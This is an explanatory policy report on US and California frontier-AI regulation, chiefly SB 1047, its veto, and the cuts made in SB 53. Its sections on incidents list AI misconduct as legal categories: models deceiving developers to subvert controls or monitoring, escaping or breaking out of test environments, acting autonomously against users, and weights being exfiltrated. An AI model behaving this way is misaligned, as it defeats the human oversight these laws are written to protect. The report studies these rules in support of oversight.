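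Nobody outside the program can say for certain which developers take part. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies had agreed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the June order "got the balance right", and Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the administration. Both companies had also reviewed the draft framework. I expect both to participate, but their public statements are weak evidence of what they have handed over.

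By 13 October the White House still had not published the framework. Conner lists several questions this left open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question arises because the American government gets its 30 days before any "other" trusted partner, so Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release, might have to wait.

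### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking. An internal team should then check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. All of them report to an independent board committee, which is responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

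This covers more kinds of risk than the June order. The outside auditor is also a notable concession, because California's legislators had cut an audit duty from SB 53 the year before. However, the auditor's findings go to the board, none of the four layers provides for sharing them with the government or the public, and a company could ignore a damning audit without penalty.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text is compatible with Amodei's view, since the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

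The administration showed little interest in new rules for AI companies. When the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord on AI, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order, which Trump signed that day, concerned terminology and makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

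A binding federal duty would more likely come from Congress, where the Senate draft of September 2026 would let officials block an unsafe model.

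## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

California's legislature went much further than the federal government in 2024. SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophes, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to switch their models off, and withhold models that were too dangerous. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers who broke these rules.

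The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate gave it final approval 29–9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press releases *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Senate had passed an earlier, stricter version 32–1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June 2024), so the bill lost votes there even as Wiener softened it.

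### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled bill, the final text that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom, defined a new model as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost using average cloud prices when training began.

The compute and cost thresholds coincide at a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. At 50 cents, 10²⁶ operations would cost only $50 million, so the bill would apply only to models that used at least twice as many. Falling prices would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure, but it could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. The agency could therefore have exempted more models, but it would have had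 little power to cover models that cost less.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that spent less would have had no duties as a developer.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would still burden startups. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but it mistakenly counted their original training. That figure applies only to computing used to fine-tune a model that is already covered. The firm's better point was that several startups had raised well over $100 million to train models, but a startup that spends $100 million on computing for a single model can probably afford to write a safety plan.

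In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill, so it may have covered nobody when it passed.

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

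### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies built into other software.

A developer would have needed a way to halt a training run partway through, and later to take the finished model and its customized versions offline. Its safety protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework) would have had to describe when it would do so. The bill left those conditions to the developer and specified no event that would automatically force a shutdown. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company depended on the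 model.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model.

The bill did not define control. A developer clearly controls a model on its own servers but not a copy of published weights on a stranger's computer. Whether it controls weights it licenses to a cloud company is less clear and might have depended on the contract.

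The shutdown duty alarmed people who release open-weight models. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. The bill had an exception for some licensed copies, but the Chamber found it too hard to interpret. The committee responded in June by limiting the duty to derivatives that the developer controls, and the enrolled bill applied the same limit to the original model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August text confirms that the duty did not cover copies of released weights held by other people.

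So this objection does not hold for the final text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers of open models were exempt from a safety duty because nobody can switch off every copy of their models, even though that is one reason such models could be dangerous.

He also considered whether a hacker or hostile government might hijack a shutdown mechanism, and concluded that being unable to shut a model down was the much greater danger. That seems right for models on a company's own servers. Whoever runs a server can already turn it off, so the duty mainly required developers to prepare to shut models down quickly and to decide in advance when they would do so.

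### The ban on dangerous releases

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from offering a model to the public or to customers if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not have used such a model itself for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it could not, for example, have used the model internally to write software.

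SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess its model, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and judge the remaining risk itself. Within 30 days after the model's first release or use, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance. The bill would not have created a licensing system, because no official would have had to approve a release.

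The June amendments strengthened the ban on dangerous releases. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from such a release, and the Assembly committee worried that this arguably required a company only to try its best not to release the model.

The objection about open weights is stronger here than it was against the shutdown duty. A developer had to consider what people could do with modified copies, and modifying a model takes little data. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI originally trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the bill kept the original developer responsible until someone else had modified the model using nearly a third of the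 computing power that set the threshold for a new model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under every modification below that level.

The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and held them responsible only for harm they had caused or materially enabled. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the original developer would not be liable if an attacker modified a safe model but could just as easily have built an equally dangerous one from scratch.

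Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that people worried about most. A court might well have rejected that reading, since the bill instructed judges to interpret it liberally and elsewhere required developers to plan for such modifications.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to keep a model's weights private if publishing them would create an unreasonable risk. Mowshowitz openly accepted this consequence. Supporters of open models could fairly dislike a rule that fell harder on them, but a bill about catastrophic risk could hardly have ignored that developers cannot take back weights once they publish them.

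### The annual audit

From 1 January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire a third-party auditor each year to check its compliance with all of its main duties, including cybersecurity, the shutdown capability, the safety protocol and the ban on dangerous releases. The developer would have had to give the auditor the unredacted documents needed for the audit.

In its report, the auditor would have had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any violations, recommend improvements, and evaluate the developer's internal controls and whether the managers responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General, who could have requested the full report. The developer could have made redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential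 information.

Auditors would have had to follow best practices and, once the Government Operations Agency issued them, binding regulations. The regulations were due by 1 January 2027, a year after the audit duty would have begun, so the first auditors might have had to work without them.

Andreessen Horowitz objected that AI safety had no standard metrics or benchmarks, which would make audits difficult for both auditors and companies. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) raised the narrower problem that auditors would have to decide whether a company had taken "reasonable care", a judgment courts normally make after something has gone wrong. Anthropic feared that badly run audits could miss the most important safety questions, but it also named third-party auditing as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

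The bill partly answered this objection by requiring a safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the company had followed them. An auditor can check without an industry-wide benchmark whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, or whether the employee who was supposed to approve a release did so. In 2024, though, the objection did hold for judging whether the tests were good enough. A year of audits before the regulations might have helped the agency write them better, but it would also have left companies unsure what their first audits had to cover.

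Anthropic noted that the bill would have required developers to undergo an audit but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The stricter June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The enrolled bill started audits two years earlier but no longer made release depend on them.

Cost was a weaker objection. Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. The market had few traders, so its estimate is weak evidence, but even a price several times higher would have been small compared with the $100 million that a covered model cost to train.

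### Liability and penalties

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same situation. To help courts apply this standard to AI, the bill listed four considerations: the quality of the company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks.

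SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation. For a first violation, a developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model, and for later violations up to 30%. The Attorney General could have collected these penalties only if the violation had injured someone, damaged property, led to its theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

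Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model. Its protocol requires two senior employees to approve any access to the weights, but the company stops enforcing the rule. A criminal group steals the weights and uses the model to attack hospitals, causing $600 million in damage.

- The penalty for a first violation would be at most $20 million.
- If the company had broken the law before, the maximum would be $60 million.
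- The Attorney General could also seek monetary damages, which might approach the full $600 million, and punitive damages on top.
- If an inspector had found the lapse before any theft and no threat was imminent, the penalty would be zero, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order the company to fix it.

The damages in this example are at least ten times the penalty, so they would have provided most of the deterrent. The penalty would have been useful for smaller cases because it did not require a critical harm. A violation that led to one injury or a modest theft could have been enough.

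The basis for the penalty had also shrunk during the year. The June version used all non-labor costs of developing the model, which would have included expenses such as data, whereas the final bill counted only computing costs.

California already had a general negligence law, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The victims of the hospital attack could therefore have sued the developer without SB 1047. Some critics argued both that the bill outlawed things that were already illegal and that it would cripple the industry. Mowshowitz replied that if the duty of care already existed, any business the bill would ruin was already breaking the law.

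SB 1047 would have changed a company's legal position. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard in a young industry. Under the bill, the victim would have had a published protocol, an audit report and the protocols of competing companies to compare. The Attorney General could have sued even if no victim had the money or patience for a case, and could have asked a court to intervene before anyone was hurt.

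The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers. Andreessen Horowitz correctly argued that the bill would have increased developers' exposure, because software companies usually deal with their users by contract, and California courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship.

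The deeper disagreement was about who should be responsible when someone misuses a model. ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* reports that Meta and Google wanted the rules to target people who exploit AI systems for harm, not developers. In a letter that July, Anthropic (2024) argued that developers have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable precautions, because they can train a model to refuse to help with an attack. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it.

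Anthropic's argument is persuasive up to a point, but safeguards fail, and users have repeatedly found ways around them. A developer that tried hard and failed might still have met the standard of reasonable care.

### Incident reports

Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

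An incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of these ways:

- a model autonomously does something other than what a user asked for
- someone steals, misuses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm

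A near miss could have counted as an incident, which is valuable because near misses show where safeguards are weak while there is still time to fix them. However, an incident had to demonstrably increase risk, so companies could have disputed whether one qualified. If an AI agent deleted files its user wanted to keep, its developer could reasonably have said that the risk of mass casualties had not changed. The answer would have been less clear if an agent had broken out of a test environment.

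In its July letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, arguing that a short deadline could distract the people handling the emergency. Mowshowitz answered that 72 hours was already standard for reporting cybersecurity incidents. A developer could have sent a short notice within three days and the details later, so the burden looks manageable. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline, but SB 53 later adopted Anthropic's 15 days for most incidents.

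### How the August 2024 amendments softened the bill

Wiener had given up some of the bill's strongest provisions before it reached Newsom. The table sets out the main changes announced on 15 August, as listed in Calvin's overview.

| Subject | Before the amendments | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
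| Annual statement by a senior officer | Signed under penalty of perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Financial penalties for developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Court remedies | Full shutdown and deletion of the model named | Injunctions, with neither named |
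| Protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the Division | Published with redactions, with full copies for the Attorney General on request |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |

The biggest loss was the Frontier Model Division, which in the June version would have reviewed developers' certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, accredited auditors and published anonymized safety reports. The enrolled bill would have given the Government Operations Agency only three of the Division's duties: updating the compute thresholds, writing safety guidance and regulating audits. The Attorney General would have received the incident reports, but the bill created no specialist staff to read them and no longer provided for anonymized publication.

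Anthropic had asked for the Division to be removed from the bill because it would have had broad, vague powers and no experience of building frontier models. This was a reasonable worry about a new regulator, but without such an office, the state would also have struggled to gain that experience.

The perjury penalty was easier to give up. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that officers would face criminal charges over uncertain judgments, such as the likely size of a harm that had never happened, and that their lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable risk. Perjury requires a willful falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. But the prediction about the lawyers is plausible, and the state would have learned little from such a list. Without the penalty, existing laws against filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

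Amendments to the bill weakened the Attorney General's power to seek financial penalties but strengthened the power to seek injunctions. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June version allowed an injunction, damages or a shutdown order only after harm or when a threat was imminent, but allowed financial penalties without either. The enrolled bill required harm or an imminent threat for the penalties but not for injunctions. Calvin explained that the Attorney General would still have faced a high bar, because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic remained uneasy that the state could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred.

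Wiener also removed full shutdown from the list of things a court could order, though the bill still required developers to be able to shut their models down. The change probably mattered less than it appears to, since a court could still issue injunctions and grant "any other relief" it considered appropriate. A judge facing a dangerous model might have ordered a shutdown anyway.

Some amendments strengthened the bill. They would have given the public access to redacted protocols and audit reports, and subjected auditors to binding rules and to fines for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

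Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. A letter to the Assembly's speaker, published by the U.S. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), said the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems.

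### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom made three main criticisms in his veto message, and they hold up unevenly against the text.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He was right that the coverage was limited. A cheap model trained to design viruses would have escaped almost every duty, and the Government Operations Agency could not have lowered the $100 million threshold to reach it. The whistleblower protections were an exception, since they covered employees who warned about any dangerous AI model. But the threshold was meant to protect startups and researchers, and removing it would have made the bill far more burdensome, even though Newsom also warned against curtailing innovation. A year later, he accepted the same compute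 threshold in SB 53.

Newsom also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A developer's duties did not, in fact, depend on what its customers did with the model. But those duties concerned only catastrophic harm, and a business that used a covered model to summarize emails would have had none. The setting is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask for it in an ordinary chat window. The developer therefore has to examine the model itself.

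Newsom's remaining criticism was that the bill wasn't based on evidence about where AI was heading and might not keep pace with the technology. The bill's provisions addressed much of this. From 2027 the state would have revised the compute thresholds, safety guidance and audit rules every year, and developers would have had to review their protocols annually. Newsom praised the federal AI Safety Institute's evidence-based work as an alternative, but the bill already required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the institute's guidance.

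The complaint that the bill had no empirical basis is harder to dismiss. Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* and pointed to the leading AI researchers who had helped write the bill. Still, the bill dealt with models that mostly did not exist yet, and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a guess about when they would become dangerous. Anthropic's view that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years was also a forecast. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If so, the state would have to legislate partly on forecasts.

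Wiener added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the legislature could still change the bill. The legislature could have done little about the first criticism without starting over, but it could have added language about high-risk uses or a faster schedule for updating the thresholds.

Newsom's veto message explains why he rejected the bill as a whole, but it does not mention the shutdown duty, the audits or the liability provisions, so it gives no reason for leaving them out of the next bill. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences, which if anything favors keeping some of what he vetoed.

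## What did SB 53 leave out, and when was it cut?

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and this time Newsom signed the bill. The law has no shutdown duty, no ban on dangerous releases and no special liability for catastrophes. Wiener left these out in July 2025, when he turned SB 53 into a frontier AI bill. An Assembly committee added an audit duty that month, but legislators deleted it in early September, about a week before the final votes.

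### The California Report's case for outside assessment

SB 53 grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the working group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. They did not endorse a particular bill. They took a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check.

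*SB 53*, a 16 July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes at length the case for third-party assessment in the working group's report. Developers can disclose only what they know, and the working group thought they could not fully understand the risks of such a new technology alone. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company assigns to it. They also have more varied backgrounds, so they may notice harms that a developer's staff would overlook, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

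The working group also recorded doubts from public comments on its draft. Commenters said the field was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models.

### The bill's versions

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37–0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). In July, Senator Wiener added safety rules, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The rules would require large developers to publish a safety protocol, publish a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents.

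The later dates below come mainly from FastDemocracy, and the final votes from LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Both sites track legislation.

| Date in 2025 | What happened to SB 53 |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 28 May | The Senate passes it, without safety rules for developers |
| 8 July | Wiener adds the safety rules |
| 16 July | The Assembly privacy committee approves it 9–0 and adds audits |
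| 29 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it 11–1, with amendments |
| 2 and 5 September | Two rounds of amendments, which remove the audits |
| 12 September | The Assembly passes it 59–7 |
| 13 September | The Senate gives final approval, 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

The 8 July version of SB 53 left the decision to release a model entirely to its developer. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for going ahead. SB 1047 would have barred the release if the risk was unreasonable.

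The committee's July amendments would have required a developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled. This was a small step back toward SB 1047's shutdown requirement, though a company could have complied by answering no. The September amendments removed the disclosure requirement, and the enacted law only requires a company to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

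No version of SB 53 created a duty of reasonable care or let the Attorney General seek damages for a catastrophe. The law leaves existing rights in place, so a victim can still sue a developer for ordinary negligence.

### The audit clause

The July text would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2030. The auditor would have had to assess whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge. The second task was valuable because companies write their own protocols, and nobody can show that a company broke a promise to test its models "appropriately".

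The company would have had to hand over everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material reasonably needed for the audit. The audit team would have had to include an expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

Most of the audit findings would have stayed private. The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary within 30 days. The public would have seen only anonymized information in the Attorney General's annual report. SB 1047's audits would have started four years earlier, covered more duties and produced a redacted public report.

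The audit clause would also have delivered only part of what the California Report argued for. The working group wanted large numbers of independent people to examine the models. Under SB 53, one firm, paid by the developer, would have checked whether the developer followed its own protocol. The committee treated the two as much the same, but a developer with a weak protocol could pass such an audit even if its model was dangerous.

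The committee chose 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Deleting the audit requirement therefore had no immediate effect, since no developer would have needed an audit for years. The longer-term effect is harder to judge. The committee argued that government should help create markets that serve the public, and a fixed date would have given firms a reason to train auditors and develop standards. But if training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about 250-fold in four years, so legislators would probably have had to rewrite the clause before anyone used it. California took up AI audits again in 2026.

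Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the deletion. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (11 September 2025) attributes the late changes to "opposition concerns". Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the Public Press asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

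### Which incidents developers must report

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has four kinds of critical safety incident. The July text had five.

| Event | July 2025 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable, but with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
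| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property loss | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Reportable, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | Same exception, and the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

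The change to the reporting rule for stolen weights probably weakened the bill most. Suppose a criminal group steals a model's weights and uses the model to attack hospitals, causing $600 million in damage but no injuries. Under the July text, the developer would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it, perhaps before the attacks began. Under the enacted law, the developer would never have to report it. If a patient died as a result, the theft would become reportable, but the warning would be much less useful by then.

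Legislators had a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, which could have covered an employee who opened a file without permission. They could have fixed this by limiting the duty to theft and serious tampering.

For harm to count as catastrophic, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

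- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted definition does not mention assistance. If human hackers directed an AI model throughout an attack that caused $5 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attack was not a catastrophic risk under the law. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information available in a similar form elsewhere.

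Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The exception for evaluations makes sense because researchers deliberately create situations in which a model might deceive them, and having to report every positive result could discourage such tests.

The exception seems to cover only tests designed to elicit deception, so it would not apply if a model deceived its developer during an ordinary test of programming skill. The developer would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no way to measure that. A model that broke out of a test environment without deceiving anyone would fall outside this category of incident. These limits mattered in 2026, when the state decided that a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was not reportable.

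The duty to report when a model crossed a danger threshold would have given the state an early warning. The committee's July analysis cites 2025 statements in which Google warned that its models were close to such a threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI warned that its models were close to one for biological threats. The enacted law still requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, so many crossings should become public, but the state may learn of them later than the developer does.

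Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, which replaced the Attorney General as the recipient in September. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use.

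Business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law largely addresses this by letting a developer amend its report later.

The public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the page developers use to file confidentially. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the office's work might cost the state a few million dollars a year.

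### The lower maximum fine

The July text of SB 53 based fines on what the company knew and how dangerous the violation was. The September amendments replaced this scale with a single maximum fine.

| Violation | Maximum fine, July text | Maximum fine, enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing with such a risk, or knowing without one | $100,000 | $1 million |
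| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for the worst repeat offenders but rose a hundredfold for minor violations. News reports and the committee's own summary describe only the first change. The July text also let a company avoid a penalty for its first minor violation by correcting it within 30 days, and the enacted law does not. Business groups still objected in September that a company might owe $1 million for a paperwork error, which is unlikely because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

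The new maximum fine of $1 million is very low for serious violations. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The fine punishes a company for breaking SB 53, for example by not reporting an incident or not following its own framework, and victims can sue separately. The San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life, which treats the fine as all a company would pay for a disaster.

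SB 1047's penalties would have been much larger than SB 53's, with a maximum of at least $10 million for a first violation, but the state could have collected them only after harm occurred or when a threat was imminent. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company without waiting for either.

### Whistleblowers

The July text protected a company's employees, contractors, freelancers, board members and officers, as well as unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The enacted law protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

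Legislators also deleted a clause that would have stopped developers from silencing the outside firms they hire to assess catastrophic risk. According to the committee's September analysis, SB 53 therefore does not protect outside red-teamers and auditors. This matters because a hired tester may be the first to find that a model is dangerous.

The range of dangers that an employee may report also narrowed. In July, an employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". Now the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from those activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Employees can still report violations of SB 53 itself.

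Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and needs reasonable cause, not proof. A later San Francisco Public Press article described the law as offering no protection before harm occurs, which seems to be a misreading. The article applied the list of critical safety incidents to what employees may report, but the law uses that list to define which employees it covers.

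Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team who reveals that the company ignored its own framework should therefore have some protection. The same engineer would have much less if the company's plans were dangerous but legal, a gap the California Report had warned about.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version to the Public Press. Companies worried that protecting a large group of people might expose trade secrets or draw the companies into public disputes. That is a weak reason for excluding contractors, because even the July text protected disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people with suitable authority inside the company. It did not protect disclosures to newspapers, and it exempted employees'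 reports from the public records law.

### Redactions the state cannot inspect

Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed, and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. SB 53 doesn't give the state a right to read those versions, although the Attorney General could presumably demand them in a lawsuit.

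The San Francisco Public Press lists the clause that lets companies redact their documents among the law's main weaknesses. That clause was already in the July text, before the September amendments. When Wiener wrote the new bill, he dropped SB 1047's rule that let the Attorney General request the full documents. The September amendments indirectly widened the gap by removing audits. An auditor could have read the redacted passages, but now a company may never have to show them to anyone outside.

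### Other changes between July and September

Several less prominent amendments also reduced what companies have to do or disclose:

- **Company size:** The committee had limited the law in July to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised this to $500 million for most duties.
- **Smaller models:** The July text covered other foundation models made by a large developer. The enacted law covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and merely encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones.
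- **Detail:** A company had to describe its safety measures "in specific detail". It now has to describe how it "approaches" them.
- **Reasons for release:** A company no longer has to publish its reasoning when it decides to release a model.
- **Internal use:** Companies had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. They now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
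- **False statements:** The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk no longer applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- **Updating the law:** The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now makes annual recommendations, and the legislature has to act on them.

The change from "in specific detail" had a decent justification. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared the July requirements to making a bank publish the location of its security cameras. A company can explain how it protects model weights without giving thieves a guide, but requiring "specific detail" risked too much disclosure. Legislators could have relaxed the wording for cybersecurity alone.

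Removing the Attorney General's power is harder to defend. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it might not keep pace with the technology. But that bill would have let a state agency update the compute threshold, while SB 53 requires a new law to change it.

The casualty threshold, by contrast, became stricter, falling from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The Public Press dates this change to 5 September, but it already appears in the committee's July amendments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, had questioned the figure of 100 at a hearing. The change probably has little effect, because a pandemic or a major attack on infrastructure could easily exceed either number.

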